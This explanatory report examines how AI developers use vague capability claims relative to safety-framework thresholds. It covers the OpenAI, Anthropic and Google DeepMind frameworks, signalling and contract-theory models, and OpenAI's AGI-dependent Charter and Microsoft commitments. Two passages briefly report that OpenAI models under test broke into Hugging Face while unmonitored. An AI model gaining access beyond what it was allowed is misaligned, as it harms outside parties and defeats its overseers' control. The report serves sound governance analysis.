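# Strategic ambiguity in AI capability claims and its effect on safety thresholds

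## Safety frameworks and the capability thresholds that trigger them

Strategic ambiguity in AI capability claims is the use of wording about what a model can do that is open to several readings because the vagueness benefits the speaker. It matters for safety because the leading AI developers base their precautions on what their models can do. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when they appear. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires further safeguards. Developers also describe their models to customers, investors and journalists, usually in much looser terms, and nothing guarantees that these descriptions match the ones they use under their frameworks.

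METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gave an early outline, in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each, and prepares to pause if the mitigations are not in place. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

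### One model, step by step

Under a safety framework, if a model can do a certain thing, its developer must have certain protections in place before going further. The example used here is an imaginary model called Heron, whose developer follows the rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Before Heron exists, OpenAI staff write a threat model, an account of how an AI capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For cyberattacks, the reasoning is roughly that attackers now face bottlenecks, such as the labour of finding a usable flaw, and that a model able to break into well-defended systems by itself would remove them. Staff derive a capability threshold from the threat model, which the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews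 and approves.

Before Heron's release, the test team runs a set of automated evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign, but not proof, that a model may have reached the capability threshold. For example, if the indicative threshold is 60 per cent on a set of hacking exercises, Heron would exceed it by solving 70 per cent. The team tests a variant of Heron that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals, and gives it the best tools available. Even then, OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

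The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that Heron has or has not reached the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean trials by human experts or by an outside evaluator. The score alone does not decide the outcome, since OpenAI also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the hacking exercises had leaked into Heron's training data, for instance, the group might discount the 70 per cent score and order new tests. The group's formal conclusion is the threshold finding. The public usually learns of it from the system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model.

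If the group finds that Heron has reached the threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, and the group gives a recommendation on whether these reduce the risk enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees that decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without consulting them. OpenAI can invite outside evaluators to test a model or give an opinion, but they have no vote.

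Even who runs the tests can be disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### The levels in use in December 2026

OpenAI still appears to be working under Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains in plain language that a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at Critical could open unprecedented ones. At High, OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops the model and safeguards against misuse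 before it releases it. At Critical, the safeguards must also cover development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company would "evolve" the framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working out how to codify its new practices for training runs. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties and may define catastrophic risk differently.

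Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is at version 3.1 (April 2026). Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. Version 3.0 grouped them into misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Version 3.1 adds lower thresholds in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, explains that these trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a Critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) had already written in September 2025 that it applied mitigations ahead of the Critical levels as part of ordinary development.

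Anthropic has moved furthest from the simple if-then pattern. Its first framework defined "AI Safety Levels", packages of mitigations that a model of a given capability required, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recalls that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next package in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced that scheme in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, is the latest that Anthropic appears to have published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has four thresholds:

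- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help with novel ones
- AI systems placed where they could carry out serious sabotage
- automated research in key domains, for now assessed only for AI research itself

Anthropic's list has no thresholds for cyberattacks, though OpenAI's does. For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do as a company and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It declines to commit to the industry column unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still makes a narrower promise that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

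Anthropic's decision process resembles OpenAI's. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a Risk Report that covers, among other things, whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

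### What twelve policies contain

The if-then structure is less consistent in the other companies' policies. METR compared all twelve policies in December 2025, and the results most relevant here are below.

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
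| Testing meant to draw out a model's full capability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Only six policies have all four elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Among the others, NVIDIA's has a condition for halting development but no capability threshold, so something other than a stated level of ability has to trigger the halt. Magic's and xAI's have thresholds but lack the commitment to thorough testing, so a model could appear less capable than it is.

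The numbers had risen slightly since March 2025, when an earlier edition by METR found eight policies with conditions for halting deployment and seven with conditions for halting development. The newer numbers are now dated, because METR relied on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the change in its pause commitment, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. The counts also record only whether a clause exists, so a firm promise counts the same as a heavily qualified one.

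### Milestone claims and threshold findings

Much of what the public hears about AI capability never goes through the formal process in a safety framework. An executive may tell an interviewer that the company has reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can match people at most intellectual work) or built an "automated research intern". In a milestone claim like this, someone states publicly, outside the formal process, that a model has reached a notable stage. Nobody has to write a Capabilities Report before making such a claim, and the speaker can later explain that the term meant something more modest.

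Safeguards normally take effect only after a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold. In the introduction to its framework, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". This statement created no duty to apply safeguards, because those duties come from the framework's table of thresholds.

As a precaution, OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even if the Safety Advisory Group has not yet decided. It did so with Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had stopped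 internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The formal finding came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts had watched the model discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Two days later the company released Astra with added protections, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

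Because of the classification, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It estimates that such monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. It had also suspended some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. The threshold does not account for all of this, since OpenAI says the training pause was also a response to a July incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Still, the company publicly placed its own model at the highest level of its framework and accepted delay as a result, which a developer determined to avoid its thresholds would be unlikely to do.

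### Ambiguity and its innocent neighbours

Loose language about capability has several causes, most of which are not strategic. "Significantly help" and "hardened target" are vague because they have no sharp boundaries, but a candid author might still choose them. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework by saying they "offer important flexibility" while the science of risk assessment is young. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

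A developer can also be wrong about what its model can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. If that account is right, OpenAI made a sincere mistake and was harmed by it.

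Justified uncertainty is a separate case. When OpenAI wrote in August that it could not rule out Critical capability, the evidence was inconclusive. The company tightened its precautions while it ran more tests, and replaced the statement with a definite finding 25 days later.

Wording is strategically ambiguous when the speaker could be clearer but benefits from being vague. Outsiders can rarely observe the motive, so they have to infer it from conduct. Suspicion is reasonable if a company encourages the strong reading of a phrase among investors but retreats to the weak reading when asked about safeguards, and less so if it uses the same cautious phrase everywhere and says what evidence would settle the question. Honest and strategic ambiguity can also overlap, because a developer can exploit a threshold that is vague for good scientific reasons.

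A developer may be able to gain from being thought to have a capability while avoiding the duties attached to it. The relevant cases are those in which the public claim, as its audience was led to understand it, describes an ability at or above the threshold. A bold claim paired with a finding of "not reached" is not enough to prove this. A model may deserve to be called a research intern and still fall well short of being able to automate a laboratory. The claim and the finding are then both correct, and the developer has avoided no duties.

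## Why a developer might keep a capability claim vague

Research on deliberate vagueness long predates AI safety frameworks. In a 1984 article in *Communication Monographs*, Eisenberg argued against the usual advice that organisations should be as clear as possible, because people in organisations pursue several goals, some of which conflict, and a perfectly clear message may serve one goal while damaging another. He credited strategic ambiguity with three effects. It promotes "unified diversity", in which people accept a common statement but interpret it differently. It makes change easier, since a loosely worded goal can cover a new direction. It also "amplifies existing source attributions and preserves privileged positions", which means roughly that listeners who already trust a speaker will interpret an ambiguous message favourably.

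A company that says it is building AGI can unite employees who interpret the term differently. An engineer who expects machines to surpass people within two years and one who expects a very good coding tool can both work towards it, and nobody has deceived either of them. The ambiguity is less harmless when one person's interpretation counts for more. Annette Markham's 1996 case study of a small design company, which the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises, raised the concern that employees may be unable to voice their own views freely against a hierarchy. At an AI developer, senior managers may decide what a loosely worded threshold means, even when a tester thinks a model has crossed it.

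### Claims that listeners cannot check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from a speaker who knows a fact the listener does not and wants a somewhat different outcome. The speaker divides the range of possible truths into segments and in effect reports only which segment contains the truth. The listener learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

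Exact capability claims are not credible when a developer wants its model to be overestimated. Suppose that a model's ability is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants to estimate it correctly, while the developer wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the estimate they want. If the public took exact figures at face value, a developer with a model at 50 would announce 60, so the public learns to distrust exact figures. At most two messages remain credible, one for models below 30 and one for models above. The public guesses 15 when it hears the first and 65 when it hears the second. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 wants a guess of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to misreport.

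If the developer wants only 5 extra points, it can credibly send three different messages, with the boundaries between them near 13 and 47. If it wants 25 or more, its messages carry no information.

In this example, the public guesses correctly on average but loses detail, especially at the top of the scale. With a bias of 10 points, every model from 30 to 100 gets the same description, so that description would not show whether a model had passed a capability threshold at 80. If a developer instead wanted a regulator to underestimate its model, the widest segment would be at the bottom.

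### Claims that listeners can check

In theory, a speaker who can stay silent but cannot lie gains nothing by being vague. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If a box is labelled "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer assumes that an unlabelled box is empty. Each seller therefore does best by stating the true number, and even a monopolist with poor goods cannot gain by hiding it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman whose reports may be vague but never false. Buyers treat anything he omits as bad news, so he discloses everything that matters.

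If this reasoning held for AI, developers would voluntarily describe their models precisely. But the reasoning depends on several conditions that AI companies often do not meet.

The claim has to be checkable. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can easily verify because "best" has no detailed meaning. "AGI" and "automated research intern" have the same weakness, while a score on a fixed public test is much easier to check. For qualities that are hard to describe, Grossman's remedy is a warranty or a fee that depends on the result, such as a lawyer's fee for winning. A developer confident in its "research intern" could charge only for research that the customer accepts.

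Grossman warned that his theorem also fails when disclosure is costly. For a developer near a capability threshold, the largest cost may be the safeguards that follow disclosure.

Buyers must be able to tell that a seller is holding something back. Milgrom called his assumption extreme because it lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran but didn't publish. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, and found an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, noting that sellers can curate voluntary model cards (short documents describing a model) and benchmark results.

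The last condition is that all the listeners prefer the same thing. Grossman's buyers all want more apples, so a suspicious buyer assumes the smallest number consistent with the seller's words. A suspicious safety regulator would assume the greatest ability consistent with the developer's words. On hearing "at least six", the customer would pay for six and the regulator would prepare for a hundred. Vagueness would then hurt the developer with both audiences, so it can help only if one of them is less suspicious than the theory supposes. Precautionary classification, which OpenAI applied to Astra in August 2026, makes the regulator's suspicion part of the framework by requiring the developer to treat a model as dangerous until it can rule the danger out.

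### Commitments left open on purpose

A safety framework contains promises as well as descriptions, and contract theory gives a respectable reason for leaving some promises vague. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Bernheim and Whinston (1998) showed that when a court cannot verify some parts of a party's performance, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even if the court could verify those. For example, a customer can prove that a delivery was late but not that the workmanship was careless. If the contract fixes every other detail, the customer cannot respond to carelessness. Leaving some terms open lets the customer retaliate, which gives the supplier a reason to take care.

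The argument for vague contract terms applies partly to capability thresholds. Anyone can check a model's score on a set of hacking exercises, but the danger that score is meant to indicate is much harder to establish. If a framework tied safeguards to the score alone, a developer could keep its model just below the threshold and ignore every other warning sign. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" lets its Safety Advisory Group act on those signs. However, discretion in the contract example protects the party who might be harmed, while most safety frameworks give it to the developer.

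Franchising may be a closer parallel, because the franchisor usually drafts the agreement. Zheng, Griffith and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Contract Ambiguity in Interorganizational Governance*, found that ambiguity about the franchisor's obligations can improve performance by encouraging joint problem-solving and deterring litigation, though some of the deterred complaints may be justified. However, Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, noted that loose wording in corporate acquisition agreements had led to disputes after the financial shocks of the preceding years.

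Precision also takes work, so a threshold may stay vague because nobody has yet built a test for it. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models a party who must create the evidence needed to prove a breach.

### A worked example

A small calculation combines these pressures. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model used earlier, has reached a capability threshold and that its developer knows this. The developer can issue a formal finding, or it can make an impressive but vague public claim and issue no finding. Four quantities matter:

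- *B* is the gain from being believed capable.
- *C* is the cost of the safeguards that follow a formal finding.
- λ (lambda) is the share of *B* that a vague claim still earns, between 0 and 1.
- *dP* is the expected penalty for inconsistency: the chance *d* that someone exposes it, multiplied by the penalty *P*.

The formal finding is worth *B* − *C* to the developer, and the vague claim is worth λ*B* − *dP*. Vagueness therefore pays when

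λ*B* − *dP* > *B* − *C*.

| Case | *B* | *C* | λ | *dP* | Vague claim | Formal finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 60 | 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Expected penalty | 100 | 60 | 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Sceptical listeners | 100 | 60 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Cheap safeguards | 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 90 |

With no penalty, the developer does twice as well by being vague. An expected penalty of 50 makes vagueness the worse choice, as does either of the other two changes. If only the penalty changes, the choice reverses once the expected penalty exceeds 40, so if the penalty for exposure is 200, the chance of exposure has to exceed 20 per cent. A large penalty would change little if almost nobody expected it to be enforced.

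*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the two kinds of theory above: models in which speakers can withhold information but not lie, and models of cheap talk, in which nobody can verify what speakers say. Developers usually fall between the two because they can mislead, but at some risk, and the penalty term reflects this.

The calculation probably somewhat overstates the appeal of vagueness to a developer. The developer might pay for some of the safeguards anyway, because an accident would hurt it too. It may also earn trust by reporting a finding candidly, and *B* does not include that trust. The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else, which thresholds are meant to prevent.

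### What each audience rewards

A developer might keep a capability claim vague because the same statement reaches people who want different things. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coined "glosslighting" for using a technical term that evokes a richer everyday meaning while remaining able to fall back on the narrow definition. Their examples include "agent", which suggests an independent actor to the public but can mean little more than a program that calls a model in a loop.

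Investors pay for expected growth, so a developer benefits when they take the strong reading of a vague claim. LaCroix and his co-authors argue that venture capital rewards evocative language because it makes speculative futures feel concrete and urgent. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the lack of an agreed meaning for AGI benefits investors as well as corporations, because it keeps the promise open-ended. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) likewise finds that legal and public-relations fights over the term show how people can exploit its ambiguity. For a company that sells shares, however, securities law may raise the expected penalty for misleading investors.

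Customers prefer models that do their work well, and they can try a model on their own tasks within days, so a vague claim about coding or customer service soon loses its value. Few customers will test whether a model can help build a weapon. Customers may also dislike safeguards that refuse or slow down legitimate requests, which adds lost sales to *C*.

A vague claim may also help with recruiting, though this is more of an inference. Ambitious researchers presumably want to work where progress is fastest, and some also want an employer that takes the dangers seriously. A phrase that suggests both historic progress and care about the risks appeals to both groups, much as Eisenberg's idea of unified diversity would predict.

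Regulators have the strongest interest in whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they tend to reward evidence of control. If they rely on formal findings and pay little attention to interviews, a developer can impress investors in an interview without alarming regulators.

Unlike other audiences, rivals can respond to a claim they believe by trying to catch up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A developer with a real lead may therefore keep its claims vague as a strategy to protect that lead, not to avoid safeguards.

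### Danger as advertising

A developer can also gain by making a model sound more dangerous than it is, because a warning about what a model can do also advertises it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model while helping defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competitor, and his remark does not show that Anthropic exaggerated.

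Ding's paper models two effects of a public warning. One laboratory finds verifiable evidence of danger and chooses whether to warn the public. If it does, defenders respond by reducing the risk, but a rival also sees the warning. Because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, the rival infers that the laboratory may be ahead and decides whether to speed up its own research.

The laboratory with the most valuable lead has the most to lose from a faster rival, so it stays silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. This counts somewhat against the advertising theory, because a developer that is ahead has a competitive reason to keep quiet.

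Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt itself, because it would otherwise not take on the burden of verifying the danger and provoking a rival. Outside rewards, which may include publicity, remove that guarantee. In the example, warnings with no outside reward lower the probability of an accident by 0.02 percentage points. A modest reward roughly doubles that reduction by drawing out more warnings, but a large one raises the probability by 0.08 points, because the rival then speeds up every time. The inputs are invented, and the model assumes that the danger is real, so it does not cover exaggerated warnings.

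The Heron calculation can be adapted to cover false claims of danger. Suppose that Heron has *not* reached the threshold, and that saying so would earn its developer 70. If a false finding of danger still brings the full *B* of 100, it is worth 40 when safeguards cost 60, which is less than the truth would earn, but 90 when they cost 10, which is more. So although cheap safeguards remove a reason to hide a dangerous capability, they also create a reason to invent one. An invented danger is usually a smaller safety problem than a hidden one, but repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore real ones. A declaration that is costly to the developer, such as OpenAI's over Astra, is more believable.

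### Telling strategy from honest uncertainty

LaCroix and his co-authors call a word's ordinary flexibility "innocent polysemy". They say ambiguity can work strategically without conscious intent to deceive, if institutions reward it and its effects are foreseeable. A sincere executive may repeat a phrase because investors liked it, without asking why they did. The tests below can therefore show that a pattern of ambiguity serves the developer, but not necessarily that the developer planned it.

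The simplest innocent explanation for a vague claim is that the developer is uncertain, but honest uncertainty should not consistently favour one side. Suppose a developer makes ten ambiguous statements about whether its models have reached a threshold, and later evidence settles each one. If each statement were independently as likely to resolve one way as the other, all ten would turn out to have understated the model's capabilities only about once in a thousand times. Real cases are rarely so independent or evenly balanced. A fair count also has to include every ambiguous statement, because critics tend to remember the suspicious ones. Honest uncertainty should also shrink as test results arrive, so it doesn't explain wording that stays equally vague after the evidence has become clear.

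A second sign is that a developer is precise only when precision has little downside for it. A developer might report a coding score to a tenth of a point but describe its model's skill at biological research only as "improved". That contrast is weak evidence on its own, since coding is easier to measure. Tracking a single capability over time is more informative. In the first case of the Heron table, the formal finding becomes the better choice once the cost of safeguards falls below 20. A strategic developer would therefore become precise about the capability soon after its safeguards were ready. An honest one might do the same if testing and safeguards finished together, so the dates of the internal test results can help distinguish the two.

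Some vagueness protects the public by withholding an information hazard, a fact that would help attackers if it became known. Such hazards usually justify secrecy about the method, and much less often about the level of ability. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic published summaries of the model's benchmark results and kept the details of unpatched flaws for those who could fix them. A developer with this worry can also disclose the capability in confidence to a government institute or an outside evaluator, so the hazard explanation is much weaker if the developer is equally vague in private. Ding's results suggest that it should welcome the chance to disclose confidentially, because in the example above, adding a confidential channel cuts the rival's response to each public warning from 61 per cent to 8 per cent.

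A developer may also keep a claim vague because its staff disagree about the capability, and a vague sentence may be the only one they can all sign. Drafts, votes and internal forecasts would show how far apart their estimates were, but outsiders seldom see these records unless an auditor or a court obtains them. Disagreement cannot be the reason if the staff had agreed on a definite level and the published statement blurred it. Even when staff do disagree, the developer can report the division precisely, for instance by stating that five of eight reviewers judged the threshold reached.

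## Commitments that depend on the word "AGI"

OpenAI has made two well-known commitments that depend on somebody building AGI. In its Charter, it promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was about to build AGI first. Its contract with Microsoft would have ended some of Microsoft's rights when AGI arrived. Neither document came with a public test for AGI that both believers and sceptics would accept. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived, and no known obligation took effect.

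### The Charter's definition

The OpenAI Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition leaves several choices open. "Humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones, and "highly autonomous" sets no limit on supervision. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the wages paid for them, and the definition doesn't specify whether physical work counts.

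These choices can decide whether a model qualifies. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, 60 at desks and 40 manual, and a model outperforms people at 48 of the desk tasks and none of the others. By number of tasks, it falls just short of "most", at 48 per cent. If desk tasks earn 70 per cent of all wages, split equally among them, the model passes with 56 per cent. If only desk work counts, it passes with 80 per cent.

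OpenAI's definition also varies in press coverage. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is looser still.

### The promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI said it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger could be a better than 50 per cent chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

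The Charter doesn't specify whose estimate of that chance counts. If OpenAI's staff put a rival's chance at 40 per cent and outside forecasters put it at 60, OpenAI could reasonably say the condition had not been met. Even if both agreed on 60 per cent, the commitment might not apply, because OpenAI offered the condition only as an example.

OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, which even the rival's own staff may dispute. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. OpenAI could cite such remarks as a reason not to help Anthropic, although Coxon's criticism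 applied equally to OpenAI.

The promise covers only a project that nears AGI "before we do". If OpenAI says it has already built AGI, then by its own account no rival can reach it first, and the promise can never apply. If Astra is only close to AGI, at least one rival is probably close as well. In the results OpenAI published with Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, and Astra scored 61.2. Astra scored higher on most of the other tests given to both models.

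"Assist" is just as open. It could mean handing over staff and computing power, or only sharing safety research.

### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI reaffirmed the Charter in October 2025, when it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of a nonprofit. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Both sides must consent in writing to end the agreement. Delaware's attorney general obtained a similar commitment, according to Delaware News (2025).

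It is less clear how far this binds OpenAI. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a group of public advocates, welcomed the agreements as a renewal of the promise to assist, but added that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. A duty to publish a set of principles is also weaker than a duty to carry out each one. The California agreement requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission, but its list of changes that need notice doesn't include changes to the Charter.

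OpenAI's newer statements leave the promise out. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles to guide the company's work, and Euronews (2026) noticed that none of them involved stepping aside. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That covers more partners than the Charter does, but it doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing with any of them. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the same five principles as its guide.

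Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed, but he didn't announce that OpenAI had withdrawn the Charter's promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) called on OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on its mission and to describe how it would fulfill that promise. The promise therefore formally remains in effect, though OpenAI has given little sign of preparing to keep it.

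### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the companies' AGI clause from that announcement. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. *Not For Private Gain* explains that this left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if that was better for humanity.

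The arrangement gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early, because a declaration would limit what Microsoft could use. A 2023 agreement reportedly made that harder. According to documents The Information described in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

A profit test makes sense as a financial term, since Microsoft would lose its rights at about the time the technology could repay its investment. It is a poor safety test, because a popular and harmless product could pass it while a dangerous model with few commercial uses could fail. Judging whether a technology can generate profits is also partly a matter of forecasting, so the two companies could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met the test.

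Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement named neither the panel's members nor the standard they would apply. Microsoft would lose less from such a declaration than before, because it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
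|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board, reportedly with a profit test from 2023 | Whether Microsoft's licence covered the technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to the expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods, and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
| From 27 April 2026 | Apparently nobody | Apparently nothing |

Microsoft described the trigger differently for different terms. Its exclusive rights lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence". OpenAI would share revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Until AGI was "declared", a fourth term limited the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had taken months to agree, the limit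 on Microsoft might have ended well before the revenue share did. The public summary did not settle this, though the full contract may have.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's own payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". According to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI pays 20 per cent.

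The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reached the same conclusion. The unpublished contract could still refer to AGI, but OpenAI's president has since said that AGI no longer triggers anything in it.

The amendment also removed Microsoft's strong financial reason to demand evidence of AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a declaration of AGI would have cost the company money. Since April, an OpenAI executive has been able to say that AGI has arrived without triggering any payment or verification. Such a statement is close to the cheap talk that Crawford and Sobel modelled.

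### What OpenAI's leaders said in September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At a press briefing that day, the company's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He predicted that in a few years people would look back and date AGI's creation to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model", ACS reports.

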